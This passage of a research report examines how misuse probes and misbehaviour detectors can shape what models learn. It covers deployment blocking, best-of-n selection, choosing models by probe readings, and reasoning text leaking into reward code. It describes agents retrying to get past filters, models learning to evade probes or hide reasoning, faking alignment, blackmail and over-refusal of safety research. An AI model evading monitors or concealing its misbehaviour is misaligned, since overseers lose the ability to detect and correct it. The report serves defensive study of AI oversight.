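Shire and Kim's study shows that such records are practical. They identified every model by the hash of its exact release and recorded their predictions in a dated log. Before fine-tuning their own models, they also removed 7,598 examples from one dataset and 2,243 from another because the same prompts appeared in their probe data. Such overlap is a problem even if no probe chose the examples, because a model's activations on texts it was trained on may differ from its activations on new texts.

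A developer who wants to keep fixing the problems a probe finds can check the fixes much as they would check a data filter. They hold back a second set of labelled texts from a different source and never use that set, or probes fitted to it, to choose training examples.

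## Blocking outputs with a probe in deployment

Developers can fit a misuse probe to a finished model and use the probe to screen live traffic. When a conversation scores above a threshold, the service withholds the answer or cuts it off. The probe may act on the model's outputs millions of times a day, but blocking them does not change the model's weights. Any training effect comes from how the developer later uses the conversations.

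### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues studied how to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their early-2026 work informed the probes used on live Gemini traffic. The probes they studied read activations on the user's prompt at a middle layer, so the service can step in before the model answers. Harmful requests are difficult to detect in this area because they closely resemble the everyday questions of people who defend computer systems.

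Long prompts were the hardest to classify. A simple linear probe averages its score over all tokens. If 100 tokens in a prompt of a million score 10 and the rest score −1, the average is still about −1, and the probe misses the harmful passage. Using the highest token score instead solves this, but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to trigger a false alarm. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

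The table compares this probe with two linear probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a judge. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Very long harmless prompts flagged | Short attack requests missed | Very long attack requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05 | 11.4 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 |
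| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01 | 16.8 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| Selected attention probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3 | 14.1 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 |

The selected probe came close to Flash on most of these tests at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It did worse on conversations that turned harmful over several turns, missing 26% of them while Flash missed 14%. It also missed 42% of the harmful requests that another model had reworded to get past detectors.

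A cascade combines the probe with a language model. The service accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends anything in between to the language model. When Flash classified the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores, the cascade had a lower error rate than either detector alone, although the margins of error are wide. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

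### Anthropic's probes for Claude

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every layer, both on the prompt and while the model writes its answer. A running average smooths the scores so that one odd token does not trigger a flag.

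Because one alarm stops the rest of an answer, the probe must not raise one before harm appears. But its training labels apply to whole conversations, so the harmless opening of a conversation that later becomes harmful is labeled harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's smoothed raw score at that token. A token that scores 3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one that scores −4, so rating a harmless opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss.

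If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the conversation. The final score combines both raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate language-model classifiers.

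The savings follow from a formula that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had given for two-stage systems:

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f · cost of stage 2,

where f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches stage 2. An earlier version of Anthropic's system used a small language model as its first stage. This model cost about a third as much as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the second stage on everything. The probe costs almost nothing and passed on about 5.5%, for a total of 0.055. That is an eightfold saving, which matches the reported figure. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1% if the system guarded Claude Opus 4.

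Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a detector normally scores live conversations without acting on the result. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of those that reached the second stage. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to defeat it, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation.

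Anthropic added probes to detect cyber misuse when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was also expanding its ability to block traffic it considers malicious. Anthropic expected false alarms, warning that blocking would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work" (Axios, *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026).

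### What a block changes

Let y be the answer that a model with weights θ would give, s the detector's score and τ the threshold. Then

the user receives y if s ≤ τ, and a refusal if s > τ.

The blocking rule does not update θ, so it exerts no selection pressure on the model. Replacing the detector's scores with random ones would only change which users receive refusals. After a million blocks, the model is as likely to write a harmful answer as before, and its activations on a given text are the same.

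Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic considered training the main model to classify harmful requests itself or to resist misuse directly. They kept the detector separate partly because either approach could have side effects on the model's performance, would leave less flexibility in patching it, and would complicate training.

A blocking probe can become less accurate even if the model does not change, because people who want the blocked answers can change their requests. This selects for requests that the probe misses. Refitting the probe on newer requests may help, and because the model's weights have not changed, a developer can compare the old and new probes on the same activations.

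Blocking also makes a service look safer than the model inside it. If the model would answer 100 harmful requests and the filter stops 90, users receive 10 harmful answers, but anyone who runs the same weights without the filter receives all 100.

### Choosing the best of n answers

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to the same prompt, a detector scores them, and the user receives the one with the best score. Goodfire's system used probes this way to choose among 32 corrections. Like blocking an output, this choice affects only what the user sees.

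The difference between the answers users see and the answers the model writes has a mathematical limit. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given one. For a single answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence, the same measure that the KL penalty uses, is then

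∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 32, this gives 3.47 − 0.97 = 2.50 nats (a nat, the unit of information based on natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. The calculation above assumes that no two answers are the same. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, choosing the better one shifts the distribution by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact for long answers, which a model rarely repeats word for word.

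Selection can make a rare answer common even when the overall shift is limited. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a falsehood, and the probe always scores those answers highest. If the developer shows users the highest-scoring of 32 answers, they see the falsehood whenever at least one of the 32 contains it, which happens in 1 − 0.99³² ≈ 27% of cases. The model still produces it in only 1% of answers, so users would see it at that rate again if the developer switched off the selection.

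### How blocking becomes training

The same flags and choices affect the model's weights once they help determine what it learns from. To see what would then reach the model, suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a probe flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
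| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

About 92% of the flagged requests are harmless. This may be acceptable for a block, because it inconveniences only one in a thousand harmless users.

#### Flagged conversations as refusal training

If the developer fine-tuned the model to refuse the 1,090 flagged requests, 90 of the training examples would show a correct refusal and 1,000 a mistaken one. The model would learn the probe's errors along with its successes. The selected probe for Gemini flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions but 0.7% of harmless coding prompts, so a model trained on its flags might become particularly unhelpful to people learning to defend computers. The training set would also omit the 10 harmful requests that the probe missed.

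When the probe only blocks requests, the developer can correct its false alarms by raising the threshold. But once the model has learned to refuse the wrongly blocked requests, switching off the probe won't make it answer them.

A second check can remove most of the false flags. If a larger classifier confirms 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, about 86 harmful and 50 harmless requests remain, and the wrongly flagged share of the training set falls from 92% to 37%. The second check helps only to the extent that the two detectors make different mistakes. They may share some, since Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on the probabilities that a larger classifier had assigned. Even a strict cascade can leave mostly false alarms when harm is rare. At Anthropic's rate of 0.05%, a million requests would produce 500 flags, and if only 100 of the requests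 were harmful, at least 400 of the flags would be false.

Human reviewers could remove the remaining false alarms. The probe would then determine only which requests the reviewers see, but the data would still lack the cases it misses.

Anthropic uses flagged conversations to improve its detectors. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that the company could use them for its abuse-detection systems but not for the models themselves. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, which covers its consumer products, lists a flag for safety review among the grounds for using a conversation, and includes "training models for use by our Safeguards team". Anthropic's second-stage classifier is itself a fine-tuned Claude model, so training on flagged conversations can change a language model's weights. But if the trained model serves only as a detector, it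 doesn't produce the activations that the probe reads, so training it has the same effect on the main model as refitting a probe. Fine-tuning the main model on the same conversations would change those activations.

#### Keeping only the conversations that passed

A developer might instead discard everything the filter blocked and train the next version on the remaining 998,910 conversations. Like other data filtering, this mostly helps. The number of harmful requests in the data falls from 100 to the 10 that the probe missed. The next version will also be trained on fewer of the harmless questions that set off false alarms.

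In live traffic, unlike in a fixed dataset, someone who receives a refusal may rephrase the request until it passes, and the data then contain only the successful wording. The filter therefore affects which texts exist as well as which ones the developer keeps. The developer could reduce this effect by excluding every session in which the filter flagged a request, but this would also discard more harmless conversations.

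#### Distilling the chosen answers

Best-of-n sampling becomes training when a developer fine-tunes the model to produce the chosen answers directly, usually to avoid generating n answers each time. Beirami and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, used best-of-n answers for further fine-tuning, and that several later methods train a new model to imitate the results of the selection.

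In the example where the probe gives one falsehood its highest score, a model that copied the chosen answers perfectly would write that falsehood 27% of the time. If the developer then applied best-of-32 to the new model, at least one of the 32 answers would almost certainly contain the falsehood, and after a second round of distillation the model would write it nearly every time. The bound of 2.5 nats applies to each round separately, so it does not limit how far several rounds can move the model.

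#### A filter left on during reinforcement learning

The deployment filter can also become part of the reward without anyone deciding that it should. This might happen if the training program reaches the model through the same service that customers use. Let R(x) be the task reward for an output x, and let B(x) be 1 if the filter blocks it and 0 otherwise. If a blocked attempt counts as a failure with no reward, the model actually trains on

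R(x) · (1 − B(x)).

Suppose a task can be completed in two ways, each worth 1 point, and the filter blocks the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. Their average rewards are 0.1 and 0.9, so training favours the second. That is an improvement if only the first is harmful. If both are equally harmful and the probe just detects the second less often, training selects for evasion, just as it would if the developer subtracted the probe's score from the reward. A deployment probe also normally runs on the model it monitors, so it lacks the protection of a frozen copy like Goodfire's.

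The effect of blocking depends heavily on how the program scores an attempt that produced no answer. Kramár and colleagues had a related problem when they searched for prompts to test their detectors using AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the ones that score best. Their scoring rule counted a missing response as a success, and the search sometimes found prompts that crashed the server. Counting a missing response as a failure reduced the problem. This search changed programs rather than a model's weights, but reinforcement learning could exploit the same kind of rule. If a blocked attempt scored 0.5 points and an honest attempt at a hard task averaged 0.2, a model could score higher by getting blocked.

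Discarding blocked attempts avoids both scores, but the filter then determines which attempts the model learns from, as in the screening runs of *Steering RL Training*. The developer can remove the filter's influence on training entirely by running it in shadow mode, which records its verdicts without blocking anything or changing the reward. A model with access to real tools might then do damage, so this option requires an isolated environment where harmful actions have no outside effect.

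### Adapting to a block within a session

An AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, can respond to a block without any change in its weights. If the service writes "network access denied" into the agent's context, its next activations and action depend partly on that message. The agent may then stop, ask the user for permission, or look for another way to reach the same goal.

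In the experiment by Prasad and colleagues, inserted corrections made even the untrained Gemma more accurate in the rest of its answer. A model pursuing a forbidden goal could use a block message in the same way, though Gemma's results do not show how often a model would do so.

An agent can get past a filter by trying repeatedly, even if it learns nothing from each refusal. If the filter has an independent 90% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. Limiting the number of attempts lowers that chance. Explaining in detail what set off the alarm could raise it, because the agent would learn what to change. But an honest agent needs the same detail to correct a harmless mistake, so a developer has to weigh that benefit against the risk.

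When the session ends, the adaptation normally disappears with the context, and a new session starts from the same weights. It can persist if the agent saves notes and reads them in later sessions. It can also enter the weights if the developer trains on transcripts of completed tasks, since a session where the agent got around the block may count as a success. Storing the filter's results with each transcript would let the developer find such sessions before training on them.

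## Choosing which model to keep, or which method to pursue, by a probe's reading

A developer can keep a probe out of training and still use it to decide which finished model to release or which training method to develop further. These choices affect which weights people use, so they create some selection pressure. What the developer does after a candidate fails largely determines whether that pressure favours models that escape the probe.

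### Discarding a failed model and training another

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts an argument that the researcher Matt MacDermott made in March 2025 for treating this use of a detector differently from training. In his example, a developer has a long list of training recipes, only 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend. A test for misalignment correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. The developer trains a model with a randomly chosen recipe, discards it if it fails the test, and tries other recipes until a model passes.

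Out of 1,000 models trained this way, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. Half of the passing models are therefore aligned. The same result follows from Bayes' rule in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (10 : 90) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 1 : 1.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely an aligned model is to pass than a misaligned one. Since 18% of all models pass, the developer needs about 5.6 training runs (1/0.18) on average to get one that passes.

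Suppose the developer instead adds a term to the loss that penalizes failing the test. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes, so a small change satisfies the penalty and leaves the model misaligned. If training makes this change to all 810 misaligned models that would have failed, and a similar one to the 10 aligned models that would have, all 1,000 models pass and only 100 are aligned. The likelihood ratio falls to 1, and a passing model has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as before the test.

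MacDermott is more confident about the first result than the second, because the 50% follows from the assumptions by arithmetic, while the 10% is a guess about the path training would take. That guess can be wrong, as Libon and colleagues' runs with refitted probes showed.

He also compares the two methods to ways of looking for a French speaker. Someone who stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence will probably find one. Someone who puts up a poster offering a fortune for translating the same sentence will get whoever looks it up first, because the poster gives people a chance to prepare.

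Even without preparation, a weak test does little when aligned models are rare. MacDermott grants that if 1% of recipes work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, passing raises the odds from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2% chance. Five such tests could together raise the chance to 24% if their errors were independent, because their likelihood ratios would multiply to 32. Five linear probes fitted to the same labels would probably share many errors and raise it much less.

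### When training on the test could still be better

A reply to MacDermott on the AI Alignment Forum accepted the odds formula but pointed out that training can change both factors. Training on the test probably lowers the likelihood ratio, because misaligned models learn to pass, but it may also raise the share of models that are aligned. If the likelihood ratio in MacDermott's example drops from 9 down to 1, training on the test still gives the better result whenever it raises the share of aligned models above 50%. It also makes nearly every run pass, which matters to a developer who can discard only a few large models.

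The reply also disputes how much follows from two models having similar weights, since the rest of the loss may differ greatly between them. If the ordinary loss is 10 units lower for the failing version, a penalty of 1 unit will hardly change anything. If the ordinary loss is the same for both, that penalty may be enough to turn failing misaligned models into passing ones.

The timing of a penalty could also matter. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fake the test, and its values may still be easy to change, so a penalty might make it more aligned. Later, a more capable model could satisfy the same penalty by pretending to be aligned. Some tests do harm at any stage, such as one that rewards models for confessing few mistakes. A model that never admits mistakes passes that test more easily than an honest model with a few flaws. The test's likelihood ratio is therefore below 1,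 and a developer who uses it to select a model does worse than one who keeps the first model trained.

MacDermott's calculation also treats the candidates as independent draws. Real recipes often come from the same group of people, use similar architectures and share much of their training text, so they may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the recipes work and a 50% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, and if the first candidate passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. But if ten candidates fail and the eleventh passes, the chance is only about 19%, because ten failures suggest that none of the recipes work. A developer who keeps testing candidates until one passes ends up with an aligned model about 35% of the time.

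The number of discarded models is therefore part of the evidence about the one that is kept. The reply recommends using a good detector on experimental runs to learn which recipes to abandon, instead of repeatedly drawing from the same list.

### Adjusting a recipe that failed

When a model fails a test, developers usually adjust the training method rather than replace it. They add data, change a reward or retrain from an earlier checkpoint, then run the test again. This saves a lot of money, but it gives misaligned models a new way to pass.

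Suppose a misaligned model has failed the test, and each tweak has a 5% chance of fixing it. A fixed model passes 90% of the time. Each tweak also has a 20% chance of making the model pass while leaving it misaligned, for instance by shifting its activations away from the probe's direction. Out of 1,000 tweaks, 45 produce an aligned model that passes and 200 produce a misaligned one that passes. Only 45 of the 245 passing models, or about 18%, are aligned.

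The developer gets a passing model after about four tweaks on average. The developer never uses the probe's reading in a gradient or reward, and nobody intends to hide anything. The result is worse than MacDermott's 50% partly because a tweak fixes the model less often (5%) than a new recipe produces an aligned one (10%). Also, 21% of the models still misaligned after a tweak pass the test, compared with 10% of freshly trained misaligned models.

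How often tweaks fix the model compared with how often they hide the problem matters most. A developer who finds the cause before changing anything might hide the misbehaviour with only 2% of tweaks. If the chance of a fix stays at 5%, 69% of the passing models would be aligned.

Working from exact probe scores can make the hiding more likely. The scores show the developer when a change has slightly lowered a failing model's score, which a bare report of failure would not. The change then looks like progress, and the developer builds on it. A series of small changes can defeat a probe that no single one would have defeated.

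### How much selection a choice can carry

Choosing one of N finished models passes on at most log₂ N bits, which is three bits for eight models. Repeated choices add up when each new set of candidates consists of variations on the last winner, because a variation can inherit whatever helped its predecessor score well, including any trait that hides misbehaviour. Ten rounds of choosing among eight can pass on 30 bits and make a particular outcome up to a billion times as likely. If the developer instead trains 80 unrelated models and keeps the best one, the limit is log₂ 80, or 6.3 bits, although the number of models is the same.

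The number of bits limits how far selection can go, but it doesn't determine whether the result is good. Accepting the first model that passes a test with pass rate p applies log₂(1/p) bits of selection. This is 2.5 bits in MacDermott's example, where 18% of candidates pass, and 2.0 bits in the tweaking example, where 24.5% do. The tweaking example has a much worse outcome despite slightly less selection, because more of the passing candidates are misaligned.

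A simple model shows why later rounds tend to be riskier than early ones. Let the probe's reading for a recipe be

r = a + e,

where a is how badly the resulting models behave and e is an error specific to the recipe, for example because its models represent deception in a way the probe reads poorly. If a and e vary independently and follow normal distributions with standard deviations σ_a and σ_e, then the recipe with the lowest reading owes, on average, this share of its apparent advantage to better behaviour:

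σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_e²).

At first, recipes may produce models that behave very differently. With σ_a = 2 and σ_e = 1, real improvement accounts for 80% of the winner's advantage. Once the developer has dropped the bad recipes, the remaining ones may produce models that behave almost equally well. If σ_a has fallen to 0.5 and σ_e is still 1, real improvement accounts for only 20%, and most of the winner's advantage is a low reading that its behaviour does not justify.

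The same reasoning applies to a research team that tests methods on small models and uses the winner to train a large one. The team doesn't use the probe while training the large model, but that model still inherits the effects of the winning method. Selection also accumulates across teams that test their methods against the same published probe, since each team starts from methods that earlier teams kept.

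### What happened with reused test sets

Machine-learning researchers have long had a similar problem with test sets. A test set should play no part in choosing a classifier, yet researchers use the same public ones for years. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) analyses adaptive reuse, in which the answer to one question about the held-out data influences the next question.

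Adaptive reuse of a test set can make random guesses look informative. Suppose 101 classifiers guess at random on 1,000 texts, half of them deceptive. The luckiest classifier will score about 54%. If an analyst reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below 50% and then lets all 101 vote, the vote will score about 60% on the same texts. On new texts, both the luckiest classifier and the vote would score about 50%. Picking the luckiest classifier uses at most 6.7 bits of information from the test set, while the vote uses up to 101 bits, one for each choice of whether to reverse a classifier.

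Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to release less information. Their procedure compares each result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, the analyst sees only the training result. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst sees the held-out result with random noise added. This keeps the held-out data reliable for many more questions. An audit team could apply the same idea by telling model developers only whether a model passed, not the probe's exact scores.

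Reused test sets have held up better in practice than theory suggests they might. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image collections. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and gains on the old test corresponded to larger gains on the new one. If researchers had mostly been fitting the quirks of the old images, their later gains should have shrunk on new ones. The more likely explanation for the drop in accuracy is that the new images were slightly harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants repeatedly check their progress on one set of data and receive their final rank on another, and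 found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

MacDermott cites this kind of experience to support his argument. He acknowledges that real developers don't draw recipes at random, but notes that overfitting to validation data tends to be much milder than overfitting to training data.

The comparison with probes is only partly reassuring. Image researchers overfit to the particular pictures in a test set, and new pictures with correct labels reveal this. A developer who selects models by a probe's reading can likewise overfit to particular prompts, and new prompts would reveal that too. But the developer can also overfit to the probe's systematic mistakes, such as missing lies told in technical language, and new prompts alone would not reveal those.

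### What Anthropic did with findings from inside its models

Anthropic used interpretability in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model in February 2026. Testers used steering vectors, which change a model's activations while it runs, to weaken representations that might lead the model to believe it was being tested. They ran most of the important evaluations with and without steering. Steering didn't change the weights, so the method itself put no pressure on the model to escape detection.

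The results could still have influenced whether Anthropic released the model, a choice of at most one bit. The assessment found no evidence of dangerous, consistent misaligned goals. In its sabotage risk report for the model, Anthropic also concedes that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive judgement from them alone. It relied on a mixture of evidence, including simulated scenarios and the monitoring of real use. Many of the test scenarios were generated afresh for each run, which protects against overfitting to particular prompts, as new pictures did for the image classifiers. None of the assessment's data went into training.

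Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it announced in April 2026. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the company searched the model's activations for signs that it recognised a test without saying so, then suppressed those activations to see how its behaviour changed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Its stated reason for not releasing the model more widely was the large increase in capabilities, so this is not a clear case of a company holding back a model because of a reading of its activations.

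Later the same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 despite a worrying finding, which it published. The technology site All Things How reports that suppressing the model's representations of being tested increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic noted that the result needed further work and had not fully resolved it before release. Publishing the finding did not by itself change which weights people used, though the finding may affect how the company trains later models.

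Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* gives a reason to expect more cases like this. It argues that a suspicious probe reading is unlikely to persuade decision-makers to take expensive action unless they also see the model do something they recognise as bad. If so, probe readings alone will seldom stop a release. They will more often prompt cheap changes to training, which can hide a problem, as the tweaking example shows.

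#### From an audit finding to a change in training

In its alignment risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it does not train directly on its alignment audits, its deployment monitors or its monitors of reinforcement learning. (It lists two exceptions to its broader rule against training on monitors of reasoning text or activations, both involving reasoning text.) But it acts on what these tools find, so their results inform training indirectly.

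When an audit or monitor reveals a subtle problem, the team first looks for the cause. It then builds a simple, fixed test that reproduces the problem and tries fixes on that test. The training data for the fix come from a third source that resembles neither the test nor the audit. Anthropic compares this to the usual division of data into training, validation and test sets, with the audits and monitors as the test set.

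One fix was for a model that too often refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced the refusals to an imbalance between datasets meant to teach safe behaviour in agents. The imbalance had made the model refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. After confirming that those features caused refusals, Anthropic corrected the imbalance without training on any requests about safety research. A fix for blackmail by AI agents took several months and used data very different from the evaluation that had exposed the behaviour. Anthropic has deliberately not tried to fix some other issues, such as models reporting wrongdoing to outsiders, because it has not studied their causes closely enough.

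Anthropic changed Mythos Preview itself because of what it observed in the model's early use inside the company, so these changes don't show a probe's influence. They do show how a fix can be designed to limit the reward for hiding. Anthropic added training environments that penalised behaviour such as gaining more access than a task allowed, but gave no reward for completing the task. A model that broke the rules covertly therefore gained nothing over one that obeyed them. The coding models in *Steering RL Training*, by contrast, earned points for solutions that passed the tests.

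Anthropic's process should raise the ratio of fixes to hidden problems, which decides the outcome in the tweaking example. But the audits aren't entirely separate from training, because they determine which problems the team works on, and the team may stop if the next model's audit is clean. If the team keeps changing the recipe until the audit finds nothing, the audit works like the pass-or-fail test in the tweaking example, only more slowly. Anthropic warns that iterating frequently against an evaluation, with many possible changes to choose from, can have much the same effect as training on it. The company rates the risk for Mythos Preview as low, but outsiders have no comparable data to check that rating.

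### Whether iterating trains the signal away

Researchers disagree about how long a developer can keep using a detector to improve models before the detector stops being informative. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), considers such feedback one of the main uses of interpretability. He expects more capable models to get better at acting aligned during tests, but sees no equally clear reason for them to get better at not thinking about the test. Developers could therefore use readings from inside the model to check whether a fix worked, even after they can no longer tell from its behaviour.

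Redwood Research also sees value in iterating against detectors, and even in training against them to study how to remove misalignment. It wants detectors that are robust and efficient enough for this. A reader of the essay asked how iterating against a detector differs from optimising against it, since optimisation may just produce misalignment that the detector can't see.

Sceptics argue that when a probe stops flagging a model after a change, the developer mostly can't tell whether the misbehaviour has stopped or the probe no longer detects it. A failed fix can then look exactly like a success, whereas in ordinary engineering the fault would still be visible. Defenders answer that researchers who notice a detector failing in this way can build a sturdier one, but they need some other source of evidence to notice it.

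*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests a way to give the model less information about the detector and more about the fault. When a language-model judge detects misbehaviour, developers ask it to describe what went wrong at several levels of generality, then derive principles from the descriptions and train the model on them. If a model fabricated a test result, for instance, it would learn a general rule about reporting results honestly. That rule would also cover fabrications the judge would have missed, whereas a penalty on the flagged answer would cover only what the judge caught. The proposal is plausible, but it depends on the description being right. This is harder with a probe than with a judge, because a probe outputs a number and someone still has to work out what caused it.

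Bronson Schoen, in a comment that the essay quotes, is more worried about what developers will do. He expects them to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it makes models hide their misbehaviour, which in his view puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Neel Nanda replies that outside researchers could easily run that test. He adds that a method which breaks one tool may leave others working. If linear probes fail, non-linear probes or probes for a different concept may still work. Refitting the probe before each audit also helps, though its labels limit how much.

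Redwood Research suggests using internal readings to find inputs on which a model behaves badly, but warns that enough searching might make any model look misaligned. If each search has a 1% chance of producing an alarming result from a harmless model, 500 independent searches have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one. A team that reports such a result should also report how many searches it ran.

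Researchers could test much of what is in dispute on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Hubinger proposes building some whose misalignment only interpretability can detect and practising fixes on them. Since the researchers know what flaw they planted, they can check whether a fix removed it or only stopped the probe from detecting it.

Suppose a team tries 200 tweaks on such models, and 49 of the tweaks stop the probe from detecting the flaw. If only 9 of those 49 remove the flaw, the team knows that its way of choosing tweaks mostly hides problems. It can repeat the experiment, this time searching for the cause before choosing tweaks, and see whether the share of real fixes rises. It can also measure how well other detectors still catch the flaw in the remaining 40 cases, to see whether selecting by one detector makes the others less effective.

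The results would apply to ordinary models only if planted flaws respond to tweaks as naturally arising ones do, and two experiments give some reason to doubt that. Models that Anthropic trained to lie about certain kinds of information readily admitted to lying when pressed. In another experiment, the company had to add intensive adversarial training to stop a model from confessing its planted goal. Flaws this easy to expose may also be easier to fix than the ones that worry developers most.

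## Reasoning text that reached the reward by accident

A developer can decide to keep a signal out of training and still train on it by mistake. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card saying it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. In 2026, it disclosed that programs computing the reward had received the chain of thought of several later Claude models. Such a bug has the same effect on the model as a deliberate choice, because a weight update depends only on its numerical inputs.

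Concern about reasoning text goes back largely to OpenAI. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) summarises Baker and colleagues (2025) as showing that training against a chain-of-thought monitor can teach a model to keep misbehaving while revealing less in its reasoning. OpenAI proposed training only against monitors of the model's outputs, which assumes that the reasoning stays out of the reward.

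### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with Claude Mythos Preview, reports that a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a training task). The affected tasks were computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which predict how people would rate an answer. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

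Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) lists two earlier cases. In one, a separate error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to the graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. In the other, the graders could see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

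Anthropic published new estimates in its Risk Report of August 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes and reviews.

| Model | Disclosed by April 2026 | Estimate of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Exposed, no share given | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% from the first error, also affected by the second | 0.2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Affected by the second error, no share given | – |
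| Mythos Preview | About 8% | 5.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | – | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | – | 0.27% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | – | 2.7% |

The August figures are lower bounds. Anthropic had earlier believed it had removed almost every source of leakage, but it found more on further analysis. The estimate for Mythos Preview nevertheless fell, perhaps because the August figures count only the exposed episodes that Anthropic later trained on. According to a news summary on Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic aims to bring the share below 0.1%.

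Small leaks are much harder to find than large ones. Redwood Research argues that reading 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the error that affected 8% of episodes. If the examples are independent, the chance of seeing at least one exposed episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. The chance falls to 24% at Opus 4.8's rate of 0.27%, and to 1% at a rate of 0.01%.

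### What counts as exposure

Anthropic's percentages count episodes in which the reward code received the reasoning, whether or not the code used it. Exposure affects training only if the reward changes when the reasoning changes and the answer stays the same. A program that compares the last number in an answer with the correct solution might receive the whole chain of thought and ignore it, but a preference model's score would probably depend on it.

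Suppose a user asks a model for the total of a spreadsheet it cannot open, and the model guesses. It gives the same answer in two attempts, but admits in its reasoning that it guessed in only the first. If a preference model scores the first attempt 0.5 and the second 0.8, training favours leaving out the admission. If both score 0.5, showing the reasoning to the preference model has no effect.

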